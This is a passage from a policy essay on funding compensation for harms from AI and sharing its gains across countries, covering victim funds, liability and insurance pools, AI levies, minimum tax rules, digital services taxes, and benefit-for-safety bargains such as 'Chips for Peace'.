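Criminals who download a model can run it on their own computers, so the developer has no record of what they do. In May 2026, Google said it had disrupted a group of hackers who had used a language model to find a previously unknown software flaw. Google did not name the model but said it was probably not its own Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Fortune, 2026). Google may know more than it disclosed, but few victims have comparable resources to investigate.

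Suppose a clinic in Accra loses $6,000 to a forged invoice. Hiring an expert to trace the fraud would cost more than the clinic lost. If the police caught the thief and found a downloaded model on the thief's computer, the clinic would still have to show that the fraud would have failed without the model. The thief would probably have spent the money. Even if liability rules favored the clinic on every other point, it could still have nobody to sue.

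Britain has a similar problem with untraced drivers. Their victims can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which charges every motor insurer a levy. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission considered funds of this kind for new technologies. It also suggested that governments might compensate victims of serious cybercrime as they do victims of violent crime, many of whom can already claim from the state.

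Untraced drivers were known to be driving cars, but the clinic cannot show that its thief used AI. An AI fund would therefore have to pay victims of online crime whether or not AI was involved. AI companies could reasonably object to bearing the whole cost, since people forged invoices long before chatbots existed. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could also object to paying for the consequences of other developers' decisions to publish theirs.

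The money would also run out quickly. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. A 0.1 per cent levy on OpenAI's revenue would collect $50 million a year, which could pay 25,000 victims $2,000 each if the fund limited itself to people and small organisations that had lost a large part of their income. Governments would probably have to provide most of the money from taxes, with AI companies contributing a share.

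### Work lost to lawful AI use

About 1.8 million people in the Philippines worked in call centres and other outsourced office jobs in 2024. Suppose a bank in Ohio replaces a Manila call centre with an AI system, and 3,000 people who earned $6,000 a year lose their jobs. Together they lose $18 million a year until they find other work. The size of the loss and the company that made the decision are both easy to identify.

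When a bank lawfully ends a contract with a supplier and uses a working AI product instead, the supplier's workers who lose their jobs have no legal claim against the bank or the AI company. Courts settled this principle long ago. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school nearby had forced them to cut their fees, and they lost because harm from competition alone is not a legal wrong. A rule that made the bank or the developer liable for every lost job would also apply to jobs lost to spreadsheets and washing machines.

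Governments have helped displaced workers without assigning fault. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays part of the cost of retraining and job searches when a large restructuring in an EU country puts at least 200 people out of work, and automation counts as a cause. The money comes from the EU budget, so it crosses borders. The fund is small, though, and it supports workers in countries that already share a budget. In the United States, a similar programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade stopped accepting new applications in 2022, when Congress let it lapse. Since Congress did not keep this support going for American workers, it is unlikely to start paying workers abroad.

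A cross-border fund would need a simple trigger, such as a 10 per cent fall in outsourced office jobs within a year. In the Philippines, a fall of that size would affect about 180,000 workers, and paying each of them $1,000 would cost $180 million. The fund could end up paying for job losses caused by a recession, but that is a smaller problem than making each worker prove that AI was responsible. If AI created as many jobs in Manila as it destroyed, the fund would pay nothing.

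### What happens to incentives without liability

The clinic and the call centre workers could expect as little from a lawsuit as the countries that accepted the loss and damage fund, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting payment without liability.

They would also lose little deterrence. Thieves do not care who compensates the clinic, and governments have no general reason to discourage the bank's decision, which was lawful and may be good for its customers. The exception is a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. A fund that paid for all the consequences would make publishing easier, which is a reason to keep the narrow liability rule for developers that ignore their own test results.

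Suppose that properly isolating test computers costs a developer $2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a break-in that causes $50 million of damage from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents an average of $4.5 million of damage a year, so a developer that has to pay for the damage saves money by isolating the computers. If the developer instead pays a fixed contribution to a fund, it saves $2 million a year by skipping the precaution, and other contributors pay for most of the damage when a break-in happens.

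Embarrassment and fines would still give companies some reason to be careful. Australia is planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But a fine goes to the government that imposes it, and a country without a strong regulator might never impose one. A fund could charge careless developers more, as car insurers do after a crash, but somebody would have to decide which developers had been careless, which is most of the work of a lawsuit. An industry fund makes more sense as a backup to the insurance, paying victims when a developer goes bankrupt or cannot be traced.

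### A loss larger than the company

The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If an AI model helped someone release a virus that did similar damage, a developer worth $500 billion could pay less than 4 per cent of the cost, even with everything it had. Its shareholders would lose their investment whether the damage came to $500 billion or thirty times as much, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

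Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. If a break-in caused $2 million of damage, and a court found that it had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would owe the $2 million plus $100 million in punitive damages. This gives a company a reason to worry about disasters that would bankrupt it. But nobody knows how to estimate such a chance reliably, and a court that was wrong by a factor of ten could be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, and here they would be fifty times.

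Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, instead uses nuclear power as a model. American reactor operators must each buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Trout would make AI developers strictly and solely liable for events that cause or nearly cause a catastrophe, with a cap on what they owe and compulsory insurance.

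If ten frontier developers each promised $2 billion on top of the responsible company's $500 million of insurance, the pool would hold $20.5 billion. That would cover much of the damage from an attack that blacked out a large city for a week, but only about 0.15 per cent of the cost of Covid-19. The pool would also have far fewer contributors than the tanker funds, which draw on hundreds of oil companies, and a disaster that frightened investors could leave several of the ten unable to pay at once.

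Only governments have enough money to cover losses beyond the pool. The space treaty makes the launching state pay without any cap, and a similar rule could make a government responsible for developers it licenses, which would give it a strong reason to supervise them. But $13.8 trillion is about twice what the US government spends in a year, and the liable state would probably be dealing with the same disaster at home. Capping the developers' share also leaves the public with the risk above the cap and makes dangerous development cheaper than it should be. Trout expects insurers to make up for some of this by inspecting developers and charging more for bad practice, as they do with reactors. Insurers would have to learn to do this without the long accident records they have for ships.

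## Getting states and companies to join and pay

An industry pool for AI disasters would need frontier developers to pay in and their governments to back them. A levy on AI gains would have to take a share of the same companies' revenue. Most of these companies are in the United States or China, so whether those two countries take part matters more than the rate.

### Where the United States and China stand

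| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | Never joined | Member since 1996 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Signed in 1993, never ratified | Member since 1993 |
| Nagoya Protocol | Never joined | Member since 2016 |
| Paris Agreement | Left in January 2026 | Member |
| UN climate convention | Leaves in February 2027 | Member |
| Loss and damage fund | Pledged $17.5m, left the Board in 2025 | No pledge |

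A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents of both parties have wanted to join the Law of the Sea Convention, and Bill Clinton signed the biodiversity convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either convention. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

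Senate approval does not guarantee that a commitment will last either. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, as the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reported. One was the climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it and is the only country to have announced its withdrawal, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

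China has joined all of these agreements, and its companies and agencies hold five of the ISA's exploration contracts, more than any other country's. But membership has cost it little so far. The climate convention classes China as a developing country, so it is not required to pay for loss and damage, and company contributions to the Cali Fund are voluntary. China's record is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept mandatory payments.

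### What a regime without them could collect

A levy can apply where the company is based or where its customers are. The table compares the two for a levy of 2 per cent of revenue, using illustrative round figures. In the example, AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year, of which American companies sell $90 billion, Chinese companies $8 billion and others $2 billion. Customers in the United States buy $55 billion, those in China $8 billion and everyone else $37 billion.

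| Who stays out | Members charge companies based there | Members charge for sales to customers there |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2bn | $2bn |
| China | $1.84bn | $1.84bn |
| United States | $200m | $900m |
| Both | $40m | $740m |

If both countries stay out, a levy on home companies would raise only 2 per cent of its full yield, while a levy on sales would still raise more than a third. A yearly total of $740 million, split equally among the 92 vulnerable countries on the UN's list, would give each about $8 million.

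A compensation pool would suffer more. If every contributor had to promise to pay $2 billion after a disaster, hardly any frontier developer outside the two countries could afford to join.

### Tools against hold-outs

One tool is to make access to something valuable depend on taking part. The WHO, for example, asks vaccine makers to sign a contract before they receive a flu virus. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer applied this to countries. Members stopped importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped exporting the chemicals to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did.

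In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed trade restrictions for AI like those in the ozone treaty. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from countries without approved safety rules. The ozone treaty's members already made most of the chemicals, so outsiders had more to lose than members did. If the United States stayed out of an AI regime, though, members would be refusing the products they most wanted. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, would lose a useful model so that its government could put pressure on Washington.

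Checks in the countries where a product is used are less drastic. Ports can turn away a tanker without insurance, whatever flag it flies, and the EU makes its own researchers show that they obtained genetic material lawfully. The EU's AI law also applies to foreign developers that sell there, and it sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Governments could similarly require proof of insurance or of a levy payment before a company sells AI to their citizens. This would be harder to enforce than the tanker rule, because a tanker has to enter the port to unload, while people can use a foreign chatbot from home. The check would work best on large companies that have local offices and business customers who need invoices.

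A treaty can also delay its duties until enough countries have joined, so that early members do not pay alone. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of the industrialised group's emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

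A high threshold can also give one country a veto. In 2023 negotiators published a treaty that would have let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from local customers. It needed ratification by countries holding 600 of 999 points. The United States held 486 and all other countries held 513, so the treaty could not take effect without the United States, and it has not taken effect.

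That treaty would have raised more than most proposals for AI. It would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of any profit above 10 per cent of revenue. For a chip maker with $200 billion in annual revenue and $100 billion in profit, they could tax $20 billion. At a rate of 20 per cent, they would collect $4 billion a year, although the company's home country would lose much of that amount.

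### A tax that someone else can collect

Company tax has the most developed way of dealing with countries that refuse to join. On 8 October 2021, 137 countries agreed to legislate a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries' Tax* (2026). The talks took place under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Each country puts the same rules into its own law instead of joining a treaty, and the rules determine who collects the tax when another country does not.

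Suppose a multinational AI company reports $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $50 million there, which is $100 million less than the $150 million required by a 15 per cent minimum tax.

1. The country where the company reported the profit can collect the $100 million with a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the money.
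3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the amount among themselves.

A tax haven that refuses to take part loses the revenue and gives the company no advantage, so it has a good reason to collect the tax itself, even without threats.

The rule that lets third countries collect was a problem for the United States because France, for example, could have used it to tax an American company's profits that the US had decided to tax lightly. In 2025 Republicans in Congress drafted a "revenge tax" on investors and companies from countries with such rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then persuaded the other members of the Group of Seven large, rich economies to exempt American companies in exchange for dropping the tax, Transport Topics reported. On 5 January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, accepted the exemption.

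American groups are exempt from the other two rules but still owe domestic top-up taxes, which dozens of countries have adopted. The United States taxes foreign profits at between 12.6 and 14 per cent, but it lets a company combine its profits from all foreign countries, as Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written for a US group that campaigns against tax avoidance. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Even at a 15 per cent rate, the American method would add only $10 of tax, because the company already pays 10 per cent on average. The international rules would add $15, because they apply to each country separately.

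A tax haven that repealed its top-up tax could therefore lower an American company's total tax bill again. Milin and Georges still prefer the deal to abandoning the minimum tax or to a tax and trade war, and they expect much to depend on a review that governments have promised by 2029. So far only American companies qualify, though other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028. Until then, a Chinese AI company may owe tax under rules that do not apply to its American rivals.

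Governments could copy the minimum tax's three rules for an AI levy, so that small countries would gain nothing by trying to attract developers with low charges. The tax's history suggests that the United States would demand another exemption. The rules also give the first claim to the country where the company chose to book its profits, which is more likely to be Ireland than Malawi.

The US Treasury said the January deal recognised American authority over the worldwide operations of American companies and other countries' authority over "business activity within their own borders" (Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*). That seems to leave room for a charge on sales to local customers, but the United States strongly opposes the main existing charge of that kind.

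### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country, even if they report no profit there. The rate is 2 per cent in Britain, 3 per cent in France, Italy and Spain, and 5 per cent in Austria, according to Euronews (2026). These taxes mostly cover online advertising, and some also cover the sale of data. They usually would not cover chatbot subscriptions, but they might cover advertisements shown in a chatbot.

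The five countries collected about $3.6 billion in 2025 and $13.1 billion since 2020, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the taxes discriminatory, so it has no reason to understate the burden. *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, calls the revenue disappointing and lists $956 million for Britain and $891 million for France in 2024. The revenue is small compared with those countries' budgets but large compared with other money discussed here, since five governments collect in one year about as much as the Cali Fund would raise if every company paid.

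The United States has been fighting digital services taxes since 2019. That December its trade office decided that France's tax was unreasonable or discriminatory (Skadden, *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes*, 2025). In June 2021 the office announced tariffs in response to several countries' taxes but suspended the tariffs the same day, according to documents collected by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That October, Britain and four EU countries agreed with the United States that they could keep their taxes until the treaty on the profits of the largest multinationals took effect. The treaty stalled and the agreement lapsed (Tax Foundation, 2026).

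Pressure has worked on some governments since then. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. Turkey is cutting its rate from 7.5 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2027. The European Commission removed a digital levy from its list of possible EU taxes, probably to avoid a confrontation, according to ITdaily's *EU Drops Digital Tax to Avoid Confrontation with US*. In December 2025 the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that had benefited from the American market, including Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

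On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said it would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The EU, which had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, refused to give way (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). In July Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU after it fined Google €890 million in a competition case. The law behind the investigation allows tariffs against "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" practices (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). It has become more important since February, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

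Poland published a draft of a 3 per cent tax a week after the investigation was announced. It expects to raise nearly 31.7 billion złoty over ten years, or less than $1 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku* (2026). In late November Prime Minister Donald Tusk supported an EU-wide digital tax, according to Money.pl's *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów* (2026).

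A country can tax American technology companies, at least if it is large or belongs to a large bloc. Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, could not withstand American pressure. Even for an EU member, the risk is out of proportion to the revenue. Spain collected $442 million from its tax in 2024, but a 100 per cent tariff would hit all of the roughly $20 billion of goods it sells to American buyers each year.

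The governments that take this risk keep the money. If they imposed an AI levy to pay for connections and clinics in other countries, they would be taking the same risk to benefit foreigners. I suspect few would do so unless they kept a large part of the proceeds.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

Another approach is to give countries a reason to join. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that accepted similar rules, and keep advanced chips from those that refused. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

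The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

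The argument for an AI version goes like this:

1. The leading AI countries have benefits that others want and cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. They can share these benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities.
3. They can withhold them from a country that breaks the safety rules.
4. Inspectors can tell whether a country is keeping the rules.
5. Each side can trust the other to keep its promise.
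6. So an offer of benefits can persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

Open models weaken the claim that the benefits are scarce. A ministry that can download a good model for free will not accept foreign inspectors in exchange for a slightly better one. It might accept them in exchange for things open models don't provide, such as computing power, electricity or cash.

Inspection looks more feasible, because training a frontier model takes many chips in large buildings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties and suggests one that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could halt a project. The reviewed proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.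 Any threshold would also need frequent revision as developers learn to train the same model with less computing. This makes AI harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because the amount of uranium in a bomb does not shrink every year.

A bigger difficulty is that the nuclear treaty mainly restrained countries that had no bomb. Most countries have no frontier developer either, so they would give up very little by accepting safety rules, and the rules would do little to reduce danger except stop developers from moving there to escape regulation. The offer matters more for countries that might soon catch up, such as France, India or the United Arab Emirates.

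Joining matters most for the United States and China, and neither needs the other's chatbots. If China stopped training its most advanced models in exchange for access to American ones, the United States could later cut off that access, leaving China without its own programme. China would probably also want a share in decisions, such as a veto over how the United States used its strongest models. Transferring that power would be much harder for the United States than offering money.

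### Coercion, proliferation and broken promises

Critics of the exchange see it as a way for powerful countries to control weaker ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid used as soft power and argue that countries in the global South feel growing pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. They think an American-led scheme could bring results soon but would concentrate power further.

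An offer is not coercive just because the other side badly needs it, and a country that can refuse is no worse off than before. Coercion becomes a risk once the country depends on what it was given. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly avoids this risk by writing down what each side owes. Many members still resent that five countries keep their nuclear weapons while inspectors visit everyone else.

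Sharing can also spread the capability it is meant to contain. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. Exported chips and open models carry a similar risk.

Payment may even encourage the programmes it is supposed to stop. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Other countries could conclude that a dangerous project is worth starting because someone will pay them to end it. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then the oil deliveries had often been late and the reactors were years behind schedule, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal first.

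Some states have given up their bargaining power and regretted it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology let India buy it, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India thus got a benefit that other countries had accepted inspections to receive.

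The two sides could reduce the risk by moving in small steps, or by each depositing money with a neutral bank and losing it if they cheat. But AI might eventually give one country such a large lead that it could ignore the penalty. A recipient would then want benefits that nobody can take back, such as cash or chips, while the supplier would prefer to provide access that it can cut off.

### Who controls chips and markets

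The United States has the most control over AI chips. American companies design most of them, and American law restricts exports even of some chips made abroad with American tools or software. The United States still needs a few partner countries, because Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

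In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. That share is much higher than any royalty proposed for seabed minerals, and the government could demand it because Nvidia needed an export licence. The deal shows that a charge on AI hardware is practical. However, the money goes to the US Treasury. The Netherlands or Taiwan would risk American retaliation if they imposed a charge on their part of the supply chain to raise money for poorer countries.

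Control of chips also gives other countries no leverage over the country that has it. China's hold on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment, is one of the few counterweights. In October 2025 China announced tighter export controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after the United States agreed to suspend one of its own restrictions. Other countries could hardly do the same, and China used this leverage to protect its own trade.

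Countries without chips or rare earths can still bargain with access to their customers. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for technology giants and the second largest for OpenAI, and suggest that it could demand better terms for other countries too. But India may prefer to use its market for its own benefit. It also sells a lot to the United States, and it abolished its tax on online advertising in 2025 while seeking a trade deal. China cannot bargain this way with American chatbot companies, because their chatbots are not sold there.

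Companies can also respond by leaving. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta avoided paying by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Meta could do without news, but an AI company that left a country to avoid a 2 per cent levy would lose all its sales there, so it would probably stay and raise its prices.

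A company may leave a small market if the paperwork for a levy costs more than its sales there are worth. If Kenyans spend $20 million a year on AI subscriptions, a 2 per cent levy would raise $400,000 from several companies, each of which would need an accountant and a lawyer there. The EU has solved this problem for sales tax by letting a foreign company register in one member country and file a single return for all 27. If African governments did the same for an AI levy, a company would file one return and would risk losing a much larger market if it refused to pay.
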